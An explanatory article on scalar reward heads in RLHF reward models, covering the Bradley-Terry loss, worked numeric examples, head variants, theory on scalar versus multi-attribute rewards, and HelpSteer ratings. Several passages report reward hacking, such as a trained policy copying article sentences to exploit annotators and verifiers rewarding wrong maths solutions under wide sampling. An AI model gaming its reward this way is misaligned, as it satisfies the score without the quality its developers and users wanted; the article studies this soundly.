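# Scalar reward heads (value heads) on language models, and what a single score loses of human preferences

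## How a language model's last hidden state becomes a reward

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people like better. Developers need reward models because they can't write a formula for much of what people want from an answer, such as usefulness, clarity, tact, and honesty about its limits. So they ask people to judge a sample of responses, fit a reward model to those judgements, and use its scores in place of the people when they train a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

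Most reward models are language models with one part replaced by a reward head, often called a value head. This small layer turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. The head outputs a single number, although people weigh several qualities when they judge a response and disagree with one another. Some researchers think one number is enough. Others propose modifying this mechanism to produce a score for each quality, a distribution of scores, or a score for each person. Some would have the model compare two responses directly instead of scoring them separately.

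### From predicting tokens to scoring a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector called a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer. In ordinary use, the last layer's hidden state goes into a language-modelling head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by a row gives that token's logit, and the logits determine the probability that each token comes next.

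To make a reward model, a developer removes this matrix and puts a single row of weights in its place:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the standard architecture and divides it into a backbone (the underlying language model), a pooling step that picks the vector to use, and the linear layer.

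The reward head is tiny compared with the rest of the model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built an early one on GPT-2, a language model with 1,280 entries in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its language-modelling head therefore had about 64 million weights, while the reward head had 1,280. A current example is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, which Nadaf (2026) analysed in *reward-lens*. Its head has 4,096 weights, one for each entry in the hidden state, or roughly one in two million of the model's parameters. Nearly all the computation needed to judge a response therefore happens in the backbone, which developers usually train together with the head.

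The head normally takes the final token's hidden state as input. In most language models, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the tokens before it, a restriction called causal attention, so only the final token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *You Only Judge Once* for using the last token without further pooling. Models without the restriction, such as BERT, can instead use the hidden state of a marker at the start of the text.

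Accuracy also visibly improved when Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, appended a special end-of-context token to every text and computed the score there. They suggested two reasons. One or two added words can reverse the meaning of a statement ("I would recommend this" becomes "I would recommend this to nobody"), so a sensible score depends on whether anything follows. Without the token, the model also has to produce a score while it is still uncertain whether the text has ended.

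### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual training data contain no scores at all. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. To get from such choices to numbers, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item i a positive strength p_i and sets

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. The output of a linear layer can be negative, so it cannot serve as a strength directly, but its exponential can. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert substitutes p_i = exp(r_i), then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i).

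P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is one half, and large positive numbers give values near 1. Training then looks for the weights under which the annotators' actual choices are most probable. Maximising a product of many probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so each comparison contributes

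loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss. It is log 2, or 0.693, when the two scores are equal. It shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other's, and grows almost linearly with the gap when the rejected response scores higher. With more than two responses, the same reasoning gives the probability that one is the best as exp(r_best) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the responses. Ziegler and colleagues used that form in 2019 because an annotator who has already read the prompt can choose among four continuations with little extra effort.

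The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant c to both leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, because (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j. The bias b cancels for the same reason, so this loss never trains it. Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. A reward of 2.1 on one question and 0.3 on another is therefore no evidence that the first question got the better answer. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by normalising the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's responses.

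A yes-or-no choice also discards how strongly the annotator felt. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss that required a wider gap between scores when annotators saw a large difference. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Other developers collect numerical ratings and train the head to predict them by minimizing squared error.

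### A worked example

Take a toy model whose hidden states have three entries, with b = 0 and

w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0).

Response A has the hidden state h_A = (1.0, 0.5, −0.2) and response B has h_B = (0.2, −0.5, 0.6). The rewards are

r_A = 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.0 × (−0.2) = 0.40

r_B = 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.4 × (−0.5) + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.96.

The difference is 0.56, so the model gives a probability of σ(0.56) = 0.636 that B is preferred. The loss is −log 0.636 = 0.452 if the annotator chose B, and −log 0.364 = 1.012 if the annotator chose A.

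Training lowers the loss by moving w in the direction of h_chosen − h_rejected, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer. With B chosen, that direction is (−0.8, −1.0, 0.8) and the probability is 0.364. A step of size 0.1 changes w to about (0.771, −0.436, 1.029), which raises the difference in reward to 0.643 and the probability of B to 0.655. A real training run repeats this correction over many thousands of comparisons while also adjusting the backbone.

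With the original weights, adding (1, 2, 0) to the hidden state of A gives (2.0, 2.5, −0.2), and the reward is still 1.6 − 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.40. The same addition turns h_B into (1.2, 1.5, 0.6), and its reward is still 0.96 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.96. The rewards stay the same because w · (1, 2, 0) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, which means that the added vector is orthogonal to w, or at right angles to it. The vector (0, 5, 2) is also orthogonal to w, and so is every combination of the two. These combinations form a plane, and adding any vector in it to the hidden state leaves the reward unchanged. In the Skywork model the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, and it can change along 4,095 independent directions without affecting the reward. If the toy model used the direction (1, 2, 0) to represent whether a response cites its sources, two responses that differed only in that respect would get the same score.

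The result is exact, but it holds only for the vector that enters the head. Earlier layers can turn a difference in an ignored direction into a difference along w, and training encourages them to. The gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen response's hidden state is always a multiple of w, so the backbone learns to represent along w whatever helps predict the annotators' choices. Researchers investigate how much information about preferences remains in the ignored directions after training by fitting simple classifiers to the hidden states.

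Because the head is linear, one can split the reward into contributions from each layer. The last hidden state is, before a final normalisation, the sum of what each layer has added to it, so each layer contributes w · (the layer's addition). Nadaf applied this to about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set of preferred and rejected responses. In the Skywork model, the difference in score between the two responses reached half its final size only after about 90 per cent of the layers. He then swapped a component's output between the two responses, ran the model again and measured how far the reward moved. Ranking components by this effect did not match ranking them by their contributions (the mean rank correlation was −0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The head's weights therefore show exactly which direction in the final hidden state determines the reward, but very little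 about which parts of the backbone the reward depends on.

### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-n. A language model produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This requires no further training, and since all the candidates answer the same prompt, the arbitrary constant does not affect which one is chosen.

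In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem and kept the one rated highest by a verifier, a model trained to score solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had only had ordinary fine-tuning. Sampling more solutions improved the results up to about 400 per problem, then made them worse. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to the search becoming wide enough to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is an early measurement of reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it should measure does not.

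The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the score changes the language model itself. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with high rewards become more probable. Ziegler and colleagues worked out much of the recipe in 2019. They started from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, put a randomly initialised linear layer on its final output, and trained the result on human choices among four continuations. Then they trained the policy with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using the modified reward

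R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and ρ the language model from which it started. The second term penalises responses that the policy now produces much more readily than the original model did. It keeps the text coherent, and it keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model had its training.

The policy produced 2 million responses during training, far more than people could have judged. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 human choices were enough, and people preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's 86 per cent of the time. The results were worse for summaries. With 60,000 human choices, the policy learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that it was exploiting the annotators' habits, because copying is an easy way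 to be accurate and some annotators seem to have looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy.

### Reward head, verifier and critic

The name "value head" has two meanings. Askell and colleagues used it for the reward head of their preference models, a layer that predicts a single score on the final token and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward still expected from a given point onwards. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict this value at every token, and the critic's output layer is also called a value head.

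The critic helps the algorithm assign credit to individual tokens, because a response of 500 tokens gets only one score, at the end. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 halfway through and the final reward is 0.96. The second half went 0.46 better than expected, so the algorithm makes its tokens more probable. This difference is called the advantage. The critic's head and the reward head have the same shape, one row of weights over a hidden state, and a developer can start the critic as a copy of the reward model. But human judgements fix the reward head's target in advance, while the critic's target changes with the policy, because the expected reward halfway through a response depends on how the policy would finish it.

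Cobbe and colleagues' verifier sits between the two. They kept the language-modelling head, reserved one special token in the vocabulary, and added two parameters, a gain that scales the token's logit and a bias that shifts it. If u is the special token's row in the vocabulary matrix, the output is gain × (u · h) + bias, which is still a linear function of the hidden state, with w equal to gain × u. They also kept training the model to predict text with the remaining logits, which gave better results than training on verification alone.

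By default, Cobbe and colleagues' verifier also gave a prediction after every token of the solution, which they called a token-level value function. The target at every token was 1 if the finished solution reached the right answer and 0 if it did not. The best possible prediction partway through a solution is therefore the probability that the solution-writing model will finish it correctly, which is what a critic for that model would estimate. A variant that predicted only at the end learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-level version overtook it. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that predicting at every token forces the model to judge the reasoning as it goes along, whereas the end-only variant could memorise final answers. With dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, the end-only variant came close to the same level.

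Later authors call this kind of model an outcome reward model, though Lambert notes that researchers use the term loosely. He compares it with the process reward model, which learns from labels on the individual steps of a solution.

| Model | Where it gives a number | What the number predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Final token | Which response people prefer | Comparisons of responses to one prompt |
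| Outcome reward model | Every token | Whether the final answer will be correct | Solutions with a right-or-wrong label |
| Process reward model | End of each reasoning step | Whether the step is correct | Labels on single steps |
| Critic | Every token | The reward still to come under the current policy | The policy's own responses during training |

### Variants of the head

Some designers doubt that one token's hidden state holds enough information to score a response. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask good research questions, feeds the head the hidden states of the last 50 tokens and uses a small attention layer to weight them. It has one head for each quality that human judges rated, and adds up the heads' outputs. In its tests, this design did better than a plain feed-forward head.

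A more common change is to make the head nonlinear by adding a second layer and an activation function between the hidden state and the score. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, compared heads of different depths. A single linear layer performed worst and two layers performed best, with no significant gain from adding more. Yang and colleagues also use two layers, which map a hidden state of 2,560 entries first to 1,024 and then to one, using about 2.6 million parameters. The first of these layers must send at least 1,536 independent directions to zero, so differences between hidden states along those directions cannot affect the score.

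Their model also departs from the usual pattern by reading all the candidate responses in one sequence and taking a score at the end of each, so a later response's score can depend on the earlier ones. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.0 to 64.8 per cent with one backbone, but only from 63.0 to 65.1 per cent with another. It also makes scoring four responses up to 3.9 times faster, because the model processes the prompt and its images only once.

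The head can also be part of the policy itself. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) added a Direct Preference Head to a language model of 551 million parameters, beside the layer that predicts tokens. The model writes several responses and scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. They did not use the score for reinforcement learning because they wanted to avoid the damage that such training can do to small models. The model averaged 60.2 per cent on a set of common-sense tests when it chose answers by the head's score, and 57.1 per cent when it chose by the probability it assigned to each answer.

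They also tested heads of different sizes: the bare linear layer, with 1,536 weights, and two nonlinear versions that added 2.4 million and 19 million parameters. With one of their loss functions, the three heads scored 75.06, 75.13 and 75.19 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and 56.5, 56.6 and 57.6 on the reading-comprehension test RACE. Adding 19 million parameters raised the score by about one point at most, which is a much weaker case for a larger head than the one in *BaseReward*. The same loss function also removes the constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves free. It judges each response separately and pulls good ones towards a fixed positive reward and bad ones towards its negative (about 2.2 and −2.2 at their setting), so zero marks the midpoint between good and bad.

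Training the backbone did matter. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović froze several Qwen 1.5 models and trained only the head and its pooling layers. With the 1.8-billion-parameter base model, the head scored higher than the model's own probabilities on GLUE (59.2 against 47.0) but much lower on RACE (46.6 against 68.1). They concluded that a frozen model's hidden states lack some features needed for long texts.

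*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) suggests that a critic can work from frozen states more easily. It replaces the separate critic network with ridge regression, a simple linear method, to estimate the expected reward from the policy's own hidden states. In tests on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B that averaged over the last ten tokens, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 with their target for every layer tested.

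A language model can also provide a reward without a head. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) contrasts explicit reward models, which have a linear head, with implicit ones, which compute the reward from the probabilities a language model assigns to the response's tokens. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the implicit kind.

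### Scalar heads in 2026

A trained scalar head is now one of several sources of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists it beside rule-based rewards, which check automatically whether an answer is right, and language models that act as judges. Rules have spread most in mathematics and programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed how much can be achieved with correctness checks, format checks and the results of running code. Such rules have no parameters to train and take very little compute to apply, but they need an answer that a machine can verify, so they don't suit tasks such as writing a condolence letter.

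Judges, which are language models that receive written criteria and write out a verdict, cover some of the remaining cases. The system converts each verdict into a number. Two reports on training agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) combine judges with rules. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a judge rates each output from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the result is combined with a right-or-wrong check in a nine-to-one ratio. *AgentOmnia* (2026) sends each attempt to a rule, a judge, or both, and reduces either verdict to 0 or 1. It also reports that generating the judges' text becomes a main bottleneck as this kind of training grows. A scalar head avoids this because it needs only one pass through the network and generates no text.

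Such heads are still used for open-ended tasks with many responses partly because they are fast, and perhaps also because they are accurate. Lambert reports that language models acting as judges tend to score below trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 per cent on six image and video benchmarks, against 69.5 for GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, acting as a judge. The lead is small, and they built two of the six benchmarks themselves. They also used reward scores to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy improved steadily with the model that reads all candidates together, but training was often unstable with a conventional head that scored each response alone.

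A scalar score can also be combined with a check of whether the answer is right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers added a trained model's score to the right-or-wrong reward so that two wrong solutions could receive different rewards. In robotics, some designs put several heads on one backbone, such as one for task progress and one for the risk of failure. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of that field, states that extra outputs add information only if each passes its own tests and the designer has a way to resolve disagreements between them.

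## The case for a single score

Defenders of the scalar head reason about written responses as they would about a robot with one score for progress and another for the risk of failure. The robot still has to move or stay put, so someone must decide how much risk a given amount of progress is worth, and that decision combines the two scores into one. Defenders can add that a single score can in principle reproduce any weighted set of scores, that a linear head is easy to fit, and that reward models with scalar heads do very well on benchmarks.

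### Choosing requires an ordering

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both require a way to tell which of two responses is better. Suppose a person's preferences over a finite set of responses are complete (for any two, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Then one can number the responses from worst to best, and one number per response is enough to compare any two.

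A policy produces each response with some probability, so comparing policies means comparing lotteries over responses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two axioms for lotteries. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the preferences do. That function is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

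Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which extends this idea to behaviour over time, is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what this assumes. Under the four axioms, we can always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth axiom: putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. A reward model that scores single responses takes the whole prompt and response as input, so it doesn't need the fifth axiom.

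Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their expected totals on several reward functions. They prove that a single reward function can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes rules that give one objective absolute priority, maximise the lowest total, or maximise one total while keeping another above a threshold.

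A small example shows why. A developer wants the most helpful policy whose average harm is at most 1. Response A has helpfulness 5 and harm 0, response B has 9 and 2, and a refusal C has 0 and 0. Always giving A is better than always giving B, because B exceeds the harm limit. But if each policy refuses half the time, the one with B is better, because it averages 4.5 for helpfulness against 2.5 and its average harm is exactly 1. The first judgement requires r(A) > r(B), while the second requires ½r(B) + ½r(C) > ½r(A) + ½r(C), which means r(B) > r(A). No scalar reward can satisfy both. The developer's goal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can also violate continuity.

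The problem arises because the limit applies to an average over many responses. If it applied to each response separately, a scalar reward could give a very low score to anything with harm above 1. It could also equal the lower of two attribute scores, or any other function of them. But it can't express goals that link one response to another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a task has one. In one kind of counterexample, whether a choice is good depends on what the policy does elsewhere. For instance, a publisher might accept either British or American spelling, as long as every answer uses the same one. A model that scores answers one at a time can't penalise a mixture without also penalising one of the two consistent policies.

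Whether a scalar reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the desired policy only has to rank first, they find that some scalar reward works for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They prefer the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones it finds.

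Risk is a less serious problem for language models than the general theory suggests. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, quotes their claim that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. The part about weighted combinations agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorem, but the part about risk is false in general. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards, each depending only on the current state and action, rank all possible sequences of events the same way, their totals can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. (The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy.) A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious by building a reward whose total is, say, the square root of the old total.

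Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments. Writing text is one, because each token makes the text longer and the model never returns to an earlier state. A developer can therefore take the square root of a finished response's score, so that a certain score of 5 beats an even chance of 11 or 0, by 2.24 to 1.66, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate object that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and may not work in another one. That objection matters little for plain text, where the environment only appends the chosen token, but it matters more for agents that use tools. Agents also receive instructions about what must remain possible, such as keeping every change to a file reversible. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such an instruction in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express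 it in all environments.

Critics of scalar rewards most directly dispute the completeness axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can only encode goals with no incomparable or incommensurable outcomes. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let annotators mark two options as incomparable and represent their judgements with several utilities, so that a clear preference arises only when one option is better on all of them. A scalar can only record an incomparable pair as a tie. But any small improvement to one option should break a tie, whereas a person who can't choose between a frank answer and a kind one may still be unable to choose after someone fixes a typo in the frank one.

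The system still has to return an answer, and even opponents of scalar reward models end up with one number. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that a learned scalar is an information bottleneck for human preferences. Their alternative, OpenRS, has a language model write criteria for each pair of responses and score the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2. To train a policy, they take a weighted average of these scores, add points for checks that a program can carry out, and use the sum as the reward. The ordering argument therefore establishes that several criteria must be combined into one number before a choice, but not that a reward head should learn that number directly from comparisons in which annotators have already made the trade-offs.

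### A gated vector is also a scalar function

Some reward models give each response a reward vector and use a gate to choose the weights from the prompt. Their final output is

R(x, y) = g_1(x) r_1(x, y) + … + g_k(x) r_k(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r_1 to r_k the attribute scores and g_1 to g_k the weights. After training, this value depends only on the prompt and the response. A scalar reward model reads both, so with a flexible enough backbone it could compute the same function and rank all responses identically.

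When the weights are constant, a weighted sum of linear attribute heads is exactly equivalent to a single linear head on the same backbone. For example, if the correctness head is (1, 0, 0.5) and the brevity head is (0, 1, −0.5), with weights 0.7 and 0.3, their weighted sum is the single head (0.7, 0.3, 0.2), which gives the same reward for every hidden state. If the weights vary with the prompt, so does the combined head, and one fixed head on the same hidden state generally can't reproduce it. The backbone would have to apply the weighting in an earlier layer, which is possible in principle, but it might not learn to do so from a limited number of comparisons.

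Existing benchmark results don't show that the gate helps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 64.3 for FsfairX, which has a scalar head, and 62.3 for ArmoRM, a gated model with the same backbone. The two models had different training data, so ArmoRM's lower score isn't evidence against the gate either.

Even if a scalar head ranked responses exactly as the weighted vector does, it would lose information that the vector keeps. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both get 0.66, but the vector shows that the first is accurate and long-winded. A developer whose users want short answers can set both weights to 0.5, and the second response then wins by 0.70 to 0.50. A scalar head outputs only the 0.66, which hides the trade-off, and changing that trade-off requires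 collecting new comparisons and retraining.

### A linear head is easy to fit

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses how much data a linear head needs. It treats the hidden state as a fixed vector φ with d entries and assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a true reward θ* · φ. The only unknown is θ*, the correct row of weights. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between hidden states. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

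Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, n the number of comparisons, and φ_i1 and φ_i0 the hidden states of the two responses in comparison i. Up to a constant C, their bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (1/n) Σ_i [ (θ̂ − θ*) · (φ_i1 − φ_i0) ]² ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ).

The left side of the bound is the typical error in the predicted score gap between two responses, averaged over the training pairs. Halving the bound requires four times as many comparisons. Here d counts only the head's weights, not the billions in the backbone.

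The factor γ equals 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)), where M is the largest reward the model allows. Raising M from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same bound by nearly 900. When one response is far better than the other, almost every annotator picks it, so the choices reveal little about how much better it is.

Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early chat model, OpenAI split such rankings into pairs. Zhu and colleagues also show that splitting rankings works, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking makes better use of a large dataset.

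Richer judgements can make a reward model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that if annotators may call two responses incomparable and the model has two or more utilities, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every answer an annotator can give. A scalar head trained on plain choices avoids this difficulty. But several linear heads, one for each attribute, need little more compute than one, so compute is a weak argument against reward vectors when there are attribute ratings to train on.

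A reward that fits the data well can still be unsafe to maximise. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible responses in which always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best expected reward, however many comparisons there are. The bound above limits errors on differences that are common in the data, but a response that rarely appears in the comparisons can get a score that is much too high, and picking the maximum favours such mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they sampled too many solutions.

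As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic algorithm. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward given by any set of weights reasonably consistent with the data, then picks the policy for which this minimum is highest. In the four-response problem, the algorithm's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is hard to do with a large neural network, but the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model has a similar effect, and Zhu and colleagues offer their result as a theoretical reason for using that penalty.

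They acknowledge that InstructGPT's developers could train the backbone along with the head, whereas their theory keeps it fixed. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović's frozen models did poorly on long texts, so the guarantee covers a setting that takes less compute to train but may work less well.

### Scalar heads trained on better data

The best practical argument for a scalar head is Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In Wang and colleagues' September 2026 comparison, the version built on Qwen3-8B averages 76.9. The next best entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a judge, averages 68.5, and a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters averages 67.8. However, the two strongest judges in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues caution that the large-scale and closed models they list are not directly comparable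 in size or training data.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a conventional reward model trained on an unusual dataset. The team used only the Bradley-Terry loss and put their effort into the data, a set of 40 million preference pairs of which they used 26 million.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines to check factual claims and a language model to run and check code. A reward model trained on machine-labelled pairs was then tested on the human-checked ones. For each human-checked pair, the system looked for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs, with the most for pairs the model got wrong. Several language models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage, which needed no people, used the best reward model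 from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked data to select from tens of millions of public pairs. It accepted existing labels where the best model was already confident.

Across seven benchmarks, the first-generation 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averages 69.1. The new models average 77.1 with 3 billion parameters and 70.9 with 0.6 billion. Both generations use scalar heads, so the head can't explain the improvement. The backbones also differ, but a model less than a tenth the size of its predecessor probably wouldn't beat it without better data.

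Liu and colleagues also compared reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B. The original Skywork model had the highest average score (71.2), ahead of every variant with a modified loss, though the closest, LDL-Reward, scored 71.0. Liu and colleagues caution that the finding may not extend beyond this model family. Their results suggest that developers have gained more from improving the data than from changing the loss. They don't show how well a model that outputs a vector or a distribution would do if trained on the same 26 million pairs. The benchmarks also treat one response in each pair as the better one, so they can't show whether the selection process removed genuine disagreement between people.

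Skywork's lead has since narrowed or disappeared, depending on the rival. Jia and colleagues report an average across four benchmarks of 84.3 for the strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which has 8 billion parameters, and 89.4 for OpenRS with a judge of 235 billion parameters. When both use Qwen3-8B as the backbone, OpenRS averages 82.6 and Skywork 77.6, but Skywork is ahead on RewardBench v2 (78.2 against 75.1) and on the Chinese part of PPE Preference, a test of agreement with human choices (76.4 against 73.5). OpenRS is far ahead on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can disregard style (92.4 against 82.6), and on the difficult questions of JudgeBench (89.5 against 73.4). OpenRS doesn't train the judge, but the judge has to write out criteria and verdicts for each pair of responses. In these tests it did so twice, once in each order, whereas Skywork's scalar head reads each response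 once.

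## The case for scoring several attributes separately

OpenRS keeps its criteria separate until the last step, but its judge must generate text for every pair of responses. A head that outputs a reward vector needs only a single pass, and the trade-offs between attributes can still be adjusted.

Suppose annotators give response A 4 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for harmlessness, and give response B 2 for both. The responses' weighted scores depend on the weight given to each attribute, which varies with who is asking.

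| Weights (correctness, harmlessness) | A: (4, 0) | B: (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A tool for professional chemists might use the second row, and a homework helper for children might use the third. Someone who has only the equal-weight score of 2.0 can't calculate either row from it, because (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all produce that score. With both ratings, a developer can also apply a rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as rejecting every response with a harmlessness rating below 1, which excludes A however correct it is.

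### The regression objective

A comparison doesn't reveal these ratings, since an annotator who picks B over A gives no reason. Annotators therefore rate each response on each attribute, and the developer trains the head to predict the ratings. With k attributes, the single row of weights becomes a matrix with k rows, and each row gives one score:

r_j = w_j · h + b_j, for j = 1, …, k.

If a_j is the annotators' rating on attribute j, the loss for one response is the squared error, added up over the attributes that someone actually rated:

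loss = Σ (r_j − a_j)², over the rated attributes j.

The hidden state in the earlier toy model was (1.0, 0.5, −0.2). With a correctness row of (2, 1, 0), a verbosity row of (1, 1, −2.5) and both biases at zero, the model predicts 2.5 for correctness and 2.0 for verbosity. If the annotators gave 3 and 1, the loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and training pushes the verbosity row down twice as hard as it pushes the correctness row up. If the model also has a harmlessness row but nobody rated this response for harmlessness, that row doesn't change. This makes it possible to train one model on several datasets that rate different attributes.

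Ratings also fix the zero point of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a score of 4 on one prompt then means a better response than a score of 2 on another. A system using best-of-n could therefore detect when even its best candidate is poor and sample more responses.

Ratings also record how much better one response is than another. Developers often convert rated datasets into comparisons, which gives a pair rated 1 and 5 the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. This is a reason to keep ratings where they exist, though only matched tests can show whether training on them produces a better reward model.

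### The HelpSteer attributes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at the chip maker NVIDIA wanted to define what makes a response helpful. For *HelpSteer*, they had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four other attributes. *HelpSteer2* used the same five attributes for another 21,362 responses, mostly written by stronger models.

| Attribute | What it measures | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
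|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | All the relevant facts, without errors | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Consistency and clarity of expression | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Whether writing it takes expertise or only basic command of the language | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 0.26 | 0.06 |

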